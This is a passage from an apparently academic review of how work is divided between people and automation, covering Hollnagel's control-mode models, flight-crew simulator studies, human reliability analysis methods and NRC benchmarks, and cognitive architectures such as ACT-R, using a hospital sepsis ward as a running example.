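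The 2023 paper argues that AI makes this approach more necessary. As machines become able to do more of what people do, whether a person or a machine is the better choice for a task will depend on circumstances designers can't fully foresee. Levels of automation focus on one person, one machine and one task, while an ambulance service has many of each. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, software sends the nearest suitable ambulance to a broken leg and another, with a crew trained in resuscitation, to a heart attack. A dispatcher notices that the first ambulance is closer to the heart attack and sends both there. In another example, a driver who finds the road blocked cuts across a golf course, and the software plans a new route from there.

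The golf course is the better example because the driver can see the blocked road and the open grass, while the software has that information only if somebody enters it or a camera supplies it. The dispatcher's contribution may not last, since better software could easily propose sending both ambulances. The paper's broader argument depends on the expectation that people will always be able to know or do some things that machines cannot. This is plausible for a nurse at the bedside but less obviously true of a doctor who reads the same record as the software.

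*Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that cognitive work analysis can produce human–AI systems that organise themselves in this way, and that analysing a whole organisation may take too much effort to be practical. Leaving several people able to do the same job is also risky. The nurse and the doctor were both free to answer the flag, and each left it to the other. If a hospital wants its staff to divide the work as they go, the software must at least show all of them who has taken responsibility for each patient, and highlight any patient nobody has taken responsibility for.

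## Flight-crew studies that treat thinking as control

Staff who divide up the work as a night goes on can lose control of it when several things go wrong at once. Erik Hollnagel built his models around this problem. He treated thinking as control, so researchers who use his models study how well people and machines, as one joint cognitive system, keep a process under control. Researchers have applied the models to driving, shipping, hospitals and air traffic control, and in most detail to airline crews in a flight simulator.

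### Four modes of control

Hollnagel's contextual control model (COCOM), published in 1993, has three parts. Competence is what a person or team can do, including the actions they have ready and the plans, procedures and rules of thumb that guide those actions. Constructs are what they currently know or assume about the situation. Control is how they choose the next action. The parts work in a loop. For example, a doctor who assumes that a patient has pneumonia chooses a suitable antibiotic, then revises the assumption if the fever persists.

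Control can be anything from very good to absent, and Hollnagel distinguished four modes along that range. Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events*, summarise the signs that separate them:

| Mode | Goals | Time available, as people see it | Checking of results | Basis for the next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Several | Abundant | Elaborate | Models and predictions |
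| Tactical | Several, but limited | Adequate | Detailed | Plans and experience |
| Opportunistic | One or two, which compete | Just adequate | Concrete | Habit and association |
| Scrambled | One | Inadequate | Rudimentary | Random |

A night doctor in the strategic mode might see that three patients could need intensive care by morning and ask for a second doctor now. In the tactical mode, the doctor works through the sepsis protocol and checks each result. In the opportunistic mode, the doctor goes to whichever alarm is loudest. In the scrambled mode, the doctor tries one thing after another without a reason. The modes describe how orderly the work is, regardless of whether the doctor is relying on skills, rules or knowledge, the three kinds of thinking in Rasmussen's division.

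The relevant measure of time is how much people think they have. A correct action brings the goal closer and makes the remaining time seem longer, while a wrong one uses up time and can push a struggling doctor further towards panic.

In *Testing Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model*, Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues ran what they considered the first independent test of the model. Twenty-four teams of four, mostly students, each ran a simulated gas network for about an hour. Each person controlled one area, and teams could avoid heavy costs only by coordinating their changes. A researcher watched the videotapes and assigned each minute to one of the model's control modes.

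Hollnagel expected people to move mostly between neighbouring modes, and 275 of the 280 changes were of this kind. Three of the five exceptions went straight from tactical to scrambled, a jump the model allows. This is weaker support for the model than it seems, because anything that changes gradually will mostly move between neighbouring categories, as a room's temperature would if someone recorded it each minute as cold, cool, warm or hot. A second researcher coded three of the tapes, and the two sets of codes correlated at .793. But a correlation shows only that the coders ordered the minutes similarly, and one could have consistently chosen a higher mode than the other.

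The comparison between working arrangements is more useful to a designer. Teams sitting together spent significantly more time in the tactical mode than separated teams using an abstract display, and significantly less time in the scrambled mode than separated teams using a realistic display. Stanton and colleagues plausibly assumed that tactical control was better than scrambled control, but they did not report how the modes related to the cost of running the network.

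### Four layers at once

A crew can be flying the aircraft smoothly while heading for an airport that is about to close. To describe this, Hollnagel's extended control model (ECOM) has four layers of control that run at the same time:

| Layer | In a cockpit | On the ward | Mainly runs on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Choosing where to land | Deciding whether the patient needs intensive care | Anticipation |
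| Monitoring | Checking progress along the route | Checking whether the treatment is working | Feedback |
| Regulating | Choosing the speed the plan requires | Choosing the rate of a drip | Anticipation, with some feedback |
| Tracking | Holding that speed | Holding that rate | Feedback |

Feedback control corrects an error after it appears, as when a pump speeds up because the flow has dropped. Anticipatory control acts before there is an error, as when a crew slows down early for a sharp turn. Each layer of control sets targets for the one below and receives results from it. A person or a machine can perform any layer, and the two can swap during the work, so a designer can use the layers to describe a changing division of work between them.

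Hollnagel and David Woods wrote in 2005 that it was crucial to assume several layers, but that the exact number was not crucial. This makes the model easy to adapt and difficult to refute, since an analyst whose observations don't fit four layers can use three or five.

### Six settings for a pilot's authority

Robert Taylor used the layers in 2002 to think about authority in military cockpits. A computer would carry out tasks for the pilot, who would keep control of the critical functions. The pilot would manage this through a scheme with six settings, called PACT (pilot authorisation and control of tasks). Pilots could choose a different setting for each task, before or during a flight, or agree in advance on rules for when the system would change the setting.

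The settings specify what the computer may do, which largely determines who performs each layer. For a task such as finding a way around a storm, the division would be roughly this:

| Setting | What the computer may do | Who monitors and plans | Who regulates and tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commanded | Nothing on its own | Pilot | Pilot |
| At call | Advise if asked | Pilot, with advice on request | Pilot |
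| Advisory | Advise without being asked | Both | Pilot |
| In support | Advise, and act if authorised | Both | Computer, once the pilot agrees |
| Direct support | Act unless the pilot revokes the action | Computer, with the pilot as backup | Computer, unless the pilot revokes the action |
| Automatic | Act by itself | Computer, with the pilot watching | Computer, unless the pilot interrupts |

Targeting stays with the pilot at every setting, because the pilot decides what the flight is for and how much to delegate. A hospital could use the same scheme. The doctor might put routine blood tests on "direct support", so that the software orders them unless somebody objects, and antibiotics on "in support", so that it orders them only if somebody approves. Levels 5 and 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale differ in the same way.

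Taylor preferred Hollnagel's model to stage models because the cockpit computer had to adapt to context, including the pilot's state, the mission and the surroundings, and because pilots needed a balance between information about what would happen next and what had just happened. A simple sequence of stages leaves out both context and this balance. The layers in Hollnagel's model also make it easy to represent a pilot who is steering and replanning at once.

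These are good reasons for using the model to describe a cockpit, but they don't show that it leads to better allocations. A designer could also represent steering and replanning at once by applying the four-stage model to each separately. PACT lets the pilot decide how much to delegate, but its layers don't indicate which setting to choose when a storm is ahead and fuel is low.

### Twelve crews and a bird strike

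Woltjer and colleagues used both of Hollnagel's models to find out why some crews cope better than others with unexpected events. Twelve crews of airline pilots flew a research simulator at the Netherlands Aerospace Centre as a Boeing 747, and ten flew it as an Airbus A330. Aviation experts had designed a scenario for each aircraft.

Each 747 crew was approaching an airport after a long flight when the wind shifted and visibility dropped, so they had to break off the landing and climb away. The autopilot then stopped following the heading they had set. Birds hit the aircraft during the climb, one engine failed, and two others surged and stalled until the crew reduced their thrust. The crew could either return to land at once or first stabilise the aircraft and diagnose the problems.

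Three raters developed the coding scheme using recordings of two crews. They tried three and five layers, settled on four, and reached full agreement as they applied the scheme to the other crews. For example, they coded considering whether a second landing attempt might fail as targeting, and moving the thrust levers as tracking. Two of the raters also assigned control modes, judging how much time the crew seemed to have, how it evaluated results and what it based its actions on. They did not use the number of goals as a main sign of the mode because they found it hard to define.

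Separately, three industry experts scored each crew on the share of desirable actions it carried out. There were seven such actions for managing the engines, such as pulling back the thrust levers of the surging engines, saying aloud that they were surging and running the right checklists. Two of the crews handled the engines very differently:

| | Crew 6 | Crew 5 |
|---|---|---|
| What it did | Evaluated, acted, evaluated, acted again and recapped | Discussed the engines at length without acting |
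| Time | Created enough time to manage the situation | Had too little left after the discussion |
| Basis for action | Predictions, plans and experience | Random |
| Control mode | Tactical to strategic | Between scrambled and opportunistic |
| Desirable actions | 71% (5 of 7) | 29% (2 of 7) |

Crew 5 had information and talked about the engines, but never turned that talk into a decision that somebody carried out. Woltjer and colleagues found a similar difference more widely. In the crews that scored well, plans regularly led to actions, and instrument readings led to revised plans. The weaker crews failed to make one or the other of these links. Although this judgment is qualitative, a designer could apply it on the ward by checking whether a nurse's reading can change the doctor's plan, and whether anybody finds out when a planned blood test doesn't happen.

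The crews created some of the time pressure themselves. Crew 12 turned towards the airport early and left itself too little time, while crew 10 made time to run its procedures. A designer therefore can't predict a crew's mode just from how many minutes an emergency allows.

The autopilot fault caused little trouble. Three crews had already switched the autopilot off and experienced the fault differently. One of them, crew 6, later switched it back on to reduce its workload and then checked that it was working. Crews 10 and 12 switched the autopilot off when it failed and never reconsidered. The layers help here because they separate the decision to delegate, the act of switching the autopilot on and the later check, each of which a crew can do or omit.

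### How closely the modes match the scores

Woltjer and colleagues plotted control modes against scores for nine of the twelve crews, once for the engines and once for the second approach to the runway. They gave scrambled control a value of 1 and strategic control a value of 4, with fractions for mixtures, such as 2.75 for "tactical" with opportunistic aspects. Crews in higher modes generally scored better. The researchers gave no correlation or further statistics because the steps on such scales aren't comparable.

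Kendall's tau, the rank correlation that Onnasch and colleagues used in their meta-analysis, can be calculated from ranks alone. For the published codings, it is about .6 for the engines and .75 for the second approach. These correlations are strong but have exceptions. Crew 8 managed the engines opportunistically and crew 10 almost strategically, yet both carried out 57% of the desirable actions.

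The correlations probably overstate the association for crews in general. Woltjer and colleagues chose five crews from the lower end of the score range and four from the upper end, partly to save time. Leaving out the middle makes an association look stronger, because modes and scores are most likely to disagree for average crews. The team describes the two assessments as independent, but it had selected the crews by score, so it could have known roughly how well each had done before anyone assigned a mode.

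The two assessments also partly measure the same behaviour. Raters looked for detailed evaluation when they assigned a mode, and the experts gave credit for reviewing the aircraft's status, discussing options and assessing the runway, so a crew that talks through its options will tend to do well on both. Woltjer and colleagues reasonably criticise such checklists for comparing crews with what somebody imagined they should do. But that criticism makes the checklist an odd standard for validating their own method.

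A crew's mode also depended on the task. Crew 11 was opportunistic with the engines and scored 29%, but it was tactical to strategic on the second approach and scored 75%, even though the two tasks largely overlapped in time. A contextual model can accommodate this, but a description of a crew's mode is incomplete unless it names the task.

### Amsterdam or Brussels

The A330 crews took off from Amsterdam with a line of storms approaching. The oil in one engine overheated. Lightning then caused a thrust lever fault and made the automatic throttle unreliable in a way the aircraft's manuals do not describe. Returning to Amsterdam was convenient for the airline, but the weather was better elsewhere.

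The published results cover nine crews, which the experts scored on six actions that involved looking ahead. The four crews that scored at least 4 all landed at Brussels. Of the other five, four landed at Amsterdam, and one went to Brussels after two attempts at Amsterdam. Part of this pattern results from the scoring itself, because one of the six actions was to avoid landing at Amsterdam. Of the remaining five actions, the four higher-scoring crews carried out 3 to 5 and the others 2 or 3, so a smaller difference remains.

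In the five minutes after deciding to abandon the flight, direct actions, such as changing controls, made up 48% of activities for crews that landed at Amsterdam and 24% for crews that landed at Brussels. Some Amsterdam crews became stuck on short-term problems such as the engines and nearby weather, and discussed where to land only when they were close to the airport. Others decided quickly after checking only the weather at Amsterdam. The crews that scored well gathered information about other airports early and took less time overall to decide.

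Woltjer and colleagues also report that higher-scoring crews did more goal setting and less regulating relative to planning. The evidence for the difference in regulating is weak. The ratio of regulating to planning averaged about .60 for the four crews with the highest scores for looking ahead and .66 for the other five. The lowest ratio, .25, was for a crew that carried out only 2 of the 6 actions.

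The researchers changed their method during the analysis. They renamed the layers and then divided planning into short-term and long-term. When plots of that division showed no clear pattern, they looked more closely and identified four strategies among the nine crews. This is a sensible way to explore rich recordings, but the strategies remain a hypothesis until somebody finds them in other crews.

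### A notation that includes time

Lundberg and Johansson (2020), in *A framework for describing interaction between human operators and…*, tried to combine Hollnagel's approach with Rasmussen's. They thought Hollnagel's layers suited people who continually adjust a process, whereas Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy suited people who control it through structures set up in advance. The hierarchy describes a system at several levels, from its purpose down to its physical parts, so an operator can trace how a broken part affects the purpose, but neither the hierarchy nor Hollnagel's model shows when things happen.

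Their Joint Control Framework merges the two, along with situation awareness, into six levels:

| Level | What it concerns | A ward example |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Frames | What kind of situation this is | Sepsis, or internal bleeding |
| 5. Effects | What people want to achieve | Recovery without needless treatment |
| 4. Values | Trade-offs and priorities | Danger of delay against harm from antibiotics |
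| 3. Generic | A general plan | The standard treatment for sepsis |
| 2. Implementations | The plan fitted to the case | This drug, given now by this nurse |
| 1. Physical | Objects and readings | The pulse, the syringe |

The analyst draws the levels as six parallel lines, with time running from left to right. Marks on the lines show when and at what level somebody perceives something, decides or acts. In one example, an air traffic controller reads an aircraft's position from the radar (perception at level 1) and recognises that the aircraft is ready to land (a decision at level 6). In another, software for managing city drones displays congestion as a heat map. The controller sees the congestion, judges it and sets a limit on it, all at level 4. Without the map, the controller would have to work out the congestion from the positions of individual drones.

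A designer can draw such a score for the sepsis software before building it. Suppose the screen shows only a risk estimate, at level 4. A doctor who doubts the estimate has to check the readings at level 1, and the score shows whether the design provides a way to do this and whether the doctor must do it while three other patients need attention. Lundberg and Johansson add that no display can always provide the right information at the right time, because its designer would have to anticipate everything perfectly.

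The framework identifies where people will have to do extra mental work, but not how long the work will take or how often they will get it wrong. The levels may also be difficult to apply consistently. Lundberg and Johansson tentatively split Hollnagel's targeting layer and each level of situation awareness in two, and put frames on their own level, to align the older models. Another analyst might reasonably place "ready to land" at level 3, as a step in a standard plan. Lundberg and Johansson acknowledge that they had not validated the framework in a completed design project or measured how hard it is to use.

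### Choosing an allocation in advance

*Design of Multi-mode Support Systems for Airline Operations*, by Feigh and Pritchett, is the clearest attempt to derive an allocation from the modes. They studied the managers who delay flights, cancel them or swap aircraft when an airline's schedule breaks down, often with 40 to 50 departures an hour. A manager may compare several solutions on a quiet day but run the whole fleet an hour late on a bad one.

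Feigh and Pritchett therefore proposed dividing the work between manager and computer differently in each of three modes. In the strategic mode, the computer generates solutions and helps the manager compare them on several criteria. In the tactical mode, it supports the usual procedure, warns when the procedure no longer applies and checks the result. In the opportunistic mode, the manager thinks of the solution, and the computer tests it against a few minimum requirements and carries it out. They left out the scrambled mode, which they thought no system could support.

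Feigh and Pritchett argued that a rushed manager in the opportunistic mode has no time to describe the problem to the computer or to check its answer. Their proposal for this mode may surprise designers who expect such a manager to benefit most from a ready-made solution. Software that reads patients' records by itself removes much of the work of describing the problem, but a doctor with one minute to spare still can't check a diagnosis that takes ten minutes to verify.

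A system that changes with the user's mode needs a way to identify that mode. Feigh and Pritchett found no outward sign of it that a computer could use, but people could judge their own mode to some extent, so the researchers planned to let users switch the system themselves. In *Measuring Temporal Awareness for Human-Aware AI*, Gray, Yong and colleagues suggest that measures of how well people keep track of unfolding events could be used to classify them into the four modes. They tested 21 people on a task that required dividing time between changing demands. If such measures work, they would also reduce reliance on subjective coding.

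Some evidence supports the idea of matching. In *Adaptive Decision-Making Under Pressure* (Kim, Stanslaski and Dorneich, 2026), 37 people played an air traffic control game over three sessions at four levels of difficulty. Players who felt they had more spare mental capacity chose modes that involved more planning. On complex tasks, planning was associated with better performance when players felt they had this capacity, but with worse performance when they felt overstretched. So the strategic mode is not always best, and a screen that makes an exhausted doctor compare five treatments could do harm. The game recorded performance, but players reported their own capacity and mode in questionnaires, so some of the link between those two could come from how people describe themselves.

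COCOM therefore makes testable predictions, and some have held up in simulated tasks. ECOM and the Joint Control Framework mainly describe work, and are useful for finding a missing check or a plan that nobody can revise. None of these studies shows that designers choose better allocations with the models than without them. The simulator study could not have shown this, because all the crews in each experiment flew with the same automation. Its recommendations mostly concern training, procedures and displays.

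Stanton and colleagues changed where people sat and what they saw, then compared the control modes that followed. A hospital could compare two PACT settings for antibiotic orders in the same way. It would state beforehand which setting should leave doctors more in control, have coders who don't know the results assign the modes, and count wrong orders separately.

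## Error rates and operating records

A hospital could use a simulator trial to find out which of two settings is safer, but it might also want to know how often a doctor on the ward will let a wrong order through. Nuclear engineers have needed figures like this for decades. They use human reliability analysis to estimate the probability that a person or crew will fail at a particular task, then enter the estimate in a safety calculation with the failure rates of pumps and valves.

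Suppose, with invented figures, that a pipe in a reactor breaks once in 100 years of operation and that the crew fails to respond properly 1 time in 100. A break that nobody deals with will then happen about once in 10,000 years. If an automatic valve did the crew's job and failed only 1 time in 1,000, this accident would be ten times rarer. But if crews actually fail only 1 time in 10,000, switching to the valve would make the accident ten times more frequent. The right allocation depends on the crew's estimated failure rate, and analysts need some model of what the crew does to estimate it.

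### Steps, modes and functions

THERP (technique for human error rate prediction), whose handbook dates from 1983, divides a task into steps and gives each an error rate. For example, a nurse setting up a drip reads the order, picks the bag and sets the flow rate. Suppose nurses get these steps wrong 3, 1 and 3 times in 1,000. The chance of at least one error is then 1 − (0.997 × 0.999 × 0.997), or about 7 in 1,000. The analyst then adjusts for stress and for the chance that somebody catches the error. THERP works best for practised routines. A doctor diagnosing a fever doesn't follow a fixed list of steps, and THERP estimates failures of diagnosis mainly from how much time people have.

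CREAM (cognitive reliability and error analysis method), which Hollnagel published in 1998, starts from the working conditions. In the basic version, the analyst rates nine conditions, such as the available time and the quality of procedures, and uses the ratings to predict which of Hollnagel's control modes the crew will be in. Each mode has a range of failure probabilities, such as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 for tactical control and 1 in 10 upwards for scrambled control. These ranges are too wide to settle many comparisons between designs, but an extended version gives single figures. Hollnagel has since called the method obsolete.

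The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has developed a newer method, IDHEAS, which divides human work into five broad functions: detecting, understanding, deciding, acting and coordinating. The analyst identifies which functions a task needs and how each could fail, then combines the probabilities of those failures. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* describes a version for assessing events at existing plants. The first four functions resemble the four stages of automation, so a designer could use the same list for people and machines.

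The three methods would describe a doctor who approves the wrong antibiotic differently:

| Method | What the analyst looks for | Possible description of the error |
|---|---|---|
| THERP | Steps that people omit or get wrong | The doctor skipped the allergy record |
| CREAM | Conditions that weaken control | The doctor had too little time and chose by habit |
| IDHEAS | Functions that fail | The doctor read about the allergy but did not realise that it ruled out this drug |

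These descriptions can all be true of the same error, but they suggest different remedies, such as a compulsory check, a second doctor or a clearer warning.

### How context changes an estimate

In the extended version of CREAM, the analyst takes a base probability for an error and multiplies it by a number for each working condition. The method lists five ways of carrying out an action wrongly, such as doing it at the wrong time, and four of them have the same base probability of 0.003. Most of the multipliers are close to 1, but a few of the worst conditions, such as too little time or a poor interface, can each multiply the probability by 5. These figures come from *The International HRA Empirical Study*, a benchmark of methods that the NRC published in 2014.

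| Conditions | Calculation | Failures per 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.003 × 1 | 3 |
| One slightly unfavourable condition | 0.003 × 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Too little time | 0.003 × 5 | 15 |
| Too little time and a poor interface | 0.003 × 5 × 5 | 75 |

The action is the same in every row, so the 25-fold difference comes entirely from the context. But the analyst's judgment about context often doesn't change the result. Of CREAM's 116 multipliers, 62 are exactly 1, so an analyst can report that a condition is poor and still get the same probability. Another 15 change the estimate by only 20%.

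The estimate also depends on the rule for combining conditions. CREAM multiplies their effects, while IDHEAS-ECA normally adds them. If two conditions would each multiply the probability of failure by 5 on their own, together they multiply it by 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 under the additive rule, which would give 27 failures per 1,000 in the last row instead of 75. Choosing between these figures requires data on how bad conditions interact. The NRC paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) to evaluate the technical basis for IDHEAS-ECA's form of calculation.

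### Fourteen crews and fourteen predictions

The 2014 benchmark compared predictions with what crews did in the Halden reactor project's full-scope simulator in Norway. Fourteen licensed crews, all from the same plant, each worked through four scenarios. Two involved a ruptured steam generator tube, which lets water from the reactor leak into the steam system. The other two involved a loss of feedwater, the water that steam generators need to carry heat away. Each type had a simple version and a complex one with misleading or missing readings.

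The researchers defined 15 "human failure events", such as failing to isolate the damaged steam generator in time. Thirteen teams of analysts produced 14 sets of predictions, using methods that included THERP and CREAM. The assessors finished reviewing the predictions before they learned how the crews had performed, and the staff who analysed the crews did not know the predictions. Simulator problems reduced the number of crews with feedwater data to ten.

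Some of the results were:

| What the crew had to do | Crews that failed | Predicted probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a leaking relief valve within five minutes | 7 of 7 | Many too low |
| Start emergency cooling before the steam generators dried out, despite faulty level readings | 7 of 10 | Many too low, though most were above 0.1 |
| Find and isolate the damaged steam generator without the usual radiation readings | 7 of 14 | Many too low |
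| Reduce the reactor's pressure quickly (complex version) | 2 of 14 | Nearly all consistent with the data |
| Start emergency cooling before core damage, after missing the earlier deadline | 0 of 7 | Many too high |

"Failed" here means the crew missed a limit the researchers had set, often a deadline. For example, all 14 crews eventually isolated the damaged generator, including any that missed the limit. According to the study's summary, every crew succeeded at this task in the simple version, but a later passage implies that at least one did not.

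For the same event, the predictions differed about a hundredfold in the tube-rupture scenarios and tenfold or slightly more in the feedwater scenarios, even after the researchers excluded the highest and lowest. In the pipe example, a hundredfold difference could mean an accident every 100,000 years instead of every 1,000. No method was consistently cautious or optimistic, so a regulator can't correct for the differences by adding a fixed safety margin. As a group, the predictions ranked the hardest tube-rupture events in roughly the right order, which may be enough for a designer who only needs to know where crews will have the most trouble.

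The agreement on easier events is weak evidence for the methods. The NRC calculated that if none of 14 crews fails, the true probability of failure could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 8, a range that includes almost any sensible prediction. The errors on the hardest events are more informative. One team, using a simplified form of THERP, estimated a probability of 0.025 that a crew would miss the leaking valve. If that were right and the crews were independent, the chance that all seven would miss it would be about 6 in a trillion.

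### Where the predictions went wrong

That team had assumed that crews no longer needed to diagnose anything once they had entered the correct emergency procedure. In the simulator, crews following the procedures still had to interpret readings, choose between procedures and work out what was happening. In the complex tube rupture, most crews who found the damaged generator did so by reasoning from its rising water level, without the usual cue to change procedure. An analyst who had only the written steps would have missed these judgments.

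The same team included diagnosis for the feedwater scenarios and identified many of the influences that affected the crews. This supports including thinking in the model, but the team had already seen the tube-rupture results, so experience may also have helped.

The analysts who applied CREAM chose the same three types of failure for every event: interpreting the symptoms late, planning wrongly after too little diagnosis and acting too late. These were fair descriptions of what crews did wrong, but they produced similar probabilities for easy and difficult events. The analysts also departed from the standard procedure to get higher, more realistic figures, so it is hard to tell how much of the result is due to CREAM itself. They used the extended version, so the study didn't test whether control modes themselves predict failure.

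Methods that described in detail how a crew might fail often predicted the crews' actual difficulties. Their probabilities were not necessarily better, however, because the analysts had no reliable way to convert a description into a number. A designer might reasonably use these methods to find weak points in a display or procedure and ignore the probabilities.

The last row of the table concerns dependence, or how one failure changes the chance of the next. THERP usually assigns a higher probability to a second failure after a first. With "moderate" dependence, for example, a failure probability that would otherwise be N becomes (1 + 6N)/7, which is never less than 1 in 7. But the seven crews that missed the first deadline all started the cooling before the core was damaged. The NRC suggests that new information and changing conditions can help a crew recover. The usual approach leaves out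 these factors and focuses on whether the same crew is using the same procedure.

This is plausible, but seven crews are too few to establish it. One team predicted a probability of 0.312 for the second failure. If that were correct, all seven crews would still succeed about 7% of the time. The question still matters for the sepsis ward, where a doctor who approves a wrong drug may be less likely to question it an hour later, or may notice the mistake as soon as the patient gets worse. The first approval alone doesn't determine which.

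### Separating the analysts from the methods

The Halden study had more than one team for only one method, so it could not show how much of the disagreement came from the analysts. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) assigned each of four methods to at least two teams. Nine teams predicted how four licensed crews at a US plant would handle three scenarios. Unlike the Halden analysts, these teams could visit the plant, watch a crew in training and interview the trainers.

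The predictions differed less than at Halden, and most fell as the events became easier. Forester and colleagues could not say exactly why. The visits may have helped, but some analysts had taken part in the earlier study and most knew its results. Four crews were also too few to rule out much. At the usual 95% level, four successes out of four are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%.

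Teams using the same method sometimes reached similar estimates of total risk, even though one attributed most of it to diagnosis and another to carrying out the action. They also drew different conclusions from interviews with trainers and disagreed about how much credit to give a crew for catching its own mistakes. A safety calculation may require only the total, but a designer deciding what to automate needs to know the cause, because a machine that opens a valve on command won't help a crew that doesn't know the valve should be open.

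The NRC developed IDHEAS partly to reduce this kind of variation. *Base Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) Model Human Failure Event Application* (Hunter, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes how NRC staff have since applied the method to the human failures in the agency's standard risk models of US plants. Such work can show whether analysts find the method usable, but a blind comparison with crews, like the one at Halden, would be a much better test of whether the method's probabilities are right.

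### Crews, training records and students

The NRC gets data on human performance from several groups, each useful for different questions. Controlled experiments with licensed crews, like those at Halden, can show how professionals diagnose a rare emergency and where they go wrong because of a misleading procedure. Licensed crews are expensive and scarce, so these experiments rarely have enough failures to estimate a small probability of failure.

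The NRC's SACADA database collects records of licensed operators' simulator training, which can cover many sessions. A large set of these records could show which kinds of task crews often get wrong. But operators in training expect something to happen, and trainers choose the scenarios, so the share of training sessions with an error can't be taken as the error rate in ordinary operation. The records also cover only existing plants and procedures.

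University students are easier to recruit than licensed operators. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 1*, Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues (2023) trained students to operate a reactor using simplified control panels. A member of the research team played the senior operator to keep the students' experiences similar. The students checked readings, detected changes and carried out instructions. They lacked the knowledge to diagnose unfamiliar faults, so the experiments could study what Rasmussen called skill-based and rule-based behaviour, but not knowledge-based behaviour. Detecting changes produced the highest workload of the three tasks, whichever display the students used. A later experiment tested former licensed operators to check the findings.

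Watkins, Grasso and colleagues compared two levels of automation at the same facility in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*. In the first, the automation acted if the operator consented. In the second, more automated arrangement, it acted unless the operator objected. The second arrangement made some responses faster but did not consistently reduce workload, and in some scenarios it increased both workload and time pressure, particularly on simpler tasks. A designer can use results like these to choose which settings to test with professionals, but they don't provide an error rate for an operator who has worked with the automation for five years and has almost never had to object.

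IDHEAS takes its base probabilities and its weights for different conditions from scattered human error data, which the NRC gathered through an extensive literature review and generalised to the method's functions and conditions. Analysts can therefore estimate the probability of a failure for which no nuclear data exist. However, this assumes that missing a signal in one workplace, for example, is similar enough to missing one in another once the analyst has adjusted for the conditions.

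### A job nobody has done before

Estimating an error rate requires records of people doing the task, and a new human role has none. On the sepsis ward, records of doctors' own diagnoses don't show how often doctors will miss mistakes in the software's diagnoses. The hospital could use the error rate from another checking task, but it would then be assuming that doctors will miss mistakes at the same rate on the ward, which is what it most needs to test.

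Collecting a new record takes a long time even when the software proposes many treatments, because only the wrong proposals show how often doctors miss errors. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 treatments and 20 are wrong. If doctors miss 5 of the 20, the estimated miss rate is 25%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 49%. If an update then changes the kinds of mistakes the software makes, the old record might no longer apply.

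A designer can at least list possible failures before any data exist. Oxstrand, Le Blanc and Spielman (2015), in *Preliminary Framework for Human-Automation Collaboration*, identified seven:

- the automation fails and the operator can't recover
- the operator uses automation when it is unsuitable
- the operator doesn't use it when it is suitable
- the operator interferes with automation that is working properly
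- the operator ignores good information from it
- the operator gives it the wrong input
- the operator fails at a manual task.

Several of these failures are the opposite of automation bias, such as rejecting a correct diagnosis from the software. A trial that counts only missed software errors would not include these failures. The list has no probabilities, but the hospital can use it to decide what to record from the first day.

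### The American rule for advanced reactors

Developers of new reactors face the same lack of records. Some designs rely on physical properties to stay safe. For example, the nuclear reaction may slow down on its own as the reactor heats up. Operators of such a plant may have little to do in an emergency, and nobody has decades of experience in their job.

The NRC's rule for advanced reactors, 10 CFR Part 53, deals with this partly through function allocation. Dickerson and colleagues explain that the version proposed in October 2024 would have required applicants to identify the plant's safety functions and document how the design fulfils them. Applicants would also have had to allocate those functions among active equipment, passive features and inherent properties, and between people and automation. This would have covered the functions that need neither a person nor a machine, which the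 Fitts list omits.

The NRC affirmed the final Part 53 rule on 25 March 2026, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The rule took effect on 29 April as an optional alternative to the older licensing rules. The NRC says it gives developers more flexibility in design and operation, based on risk analyses. Where people still affect safety, those analyses need estimates of human error, and the data to support them are scarcest for the least familiar designs.

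The NRC is still changing the surrounding rules under a presidential order to reform the agency. In July 2026 it proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*), and in September it proposed changes to licensing and oversight (Law360, *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*). In October it issued a final rule that lets Part 53 applicants draw on earlier government authorisations of demonstration reactors. Those reactors could also provide the first records of the new operating jobs, if somebody records the operators' performance as well as the equipment's.

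Until such records exist, a regulator can examine what happens if the operator fails instead of estimating how often that will happen. Dickerson and colleagues cite a proposal by Green and colleagues to assess how well a design withstands human failures. If the reactor stays safe whatever the operators do or fail to do, an uncertain error rate matters much less. The sepsis ward has no equivalent of a reaction that slows itself down, but a hospital could apply the same test by assuming that the doctor approves every order and counting the wrong orders that the pharmacist and the nurse would still have a chance to stop.

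## Computer simulations of the human operator

A hospital that cannot yet observe doctors using its new software could test the design on a simulated doctor. Such a simulation can be built with a cognitive architecture, a computer program that implements a general theory of the mind and can carry out tasks. The architecture supplies whatever should be the same in every job, such as how quickly people forget, and the modeller adds the knowledge a particular job requires. If the theory is right, the simulation should produce realistic delays and errors that nobody entered by hand, even for a role with no performance records.

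### Facts, rules and fifty milliseconds

ACT-R, one of the most widely used architectures, was developed at Carnegie Mellon University. It stores facts, such as "3 + 4 = 7" or "the patient in bed 7 is allergic to penicillin", and rules that each pair a condition with an action. The program repeatedly compares its rules with its current goal, picks one that matches and carries it out. A simple mental step takes about 50 milliseconds. The program can carry out only one rule at a time, so a simulated person who is busy with one task has to delay another.

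Recalling a fact takes extra time. Each fact has an activation, A, which rises with frequent and recent use and with relevance to the current goal, and which also varies at random. Recall takes F × e^(−A) seconds, where F is a constant. With the usual settings, and ignoring relevance and chance, the recall time for a fact that somebody has used only once grows with the square root of the time since that use. A nurse who heard about an allergy 40 minutes ago would take twice as long to remember it as a nurse who heard about it 10 minutes ago. If the activation is too low, the nurse doesn't remember the allergy at all. If a similar fact is more active, the nurse may instead remember the allergy of the patient in the next bed.

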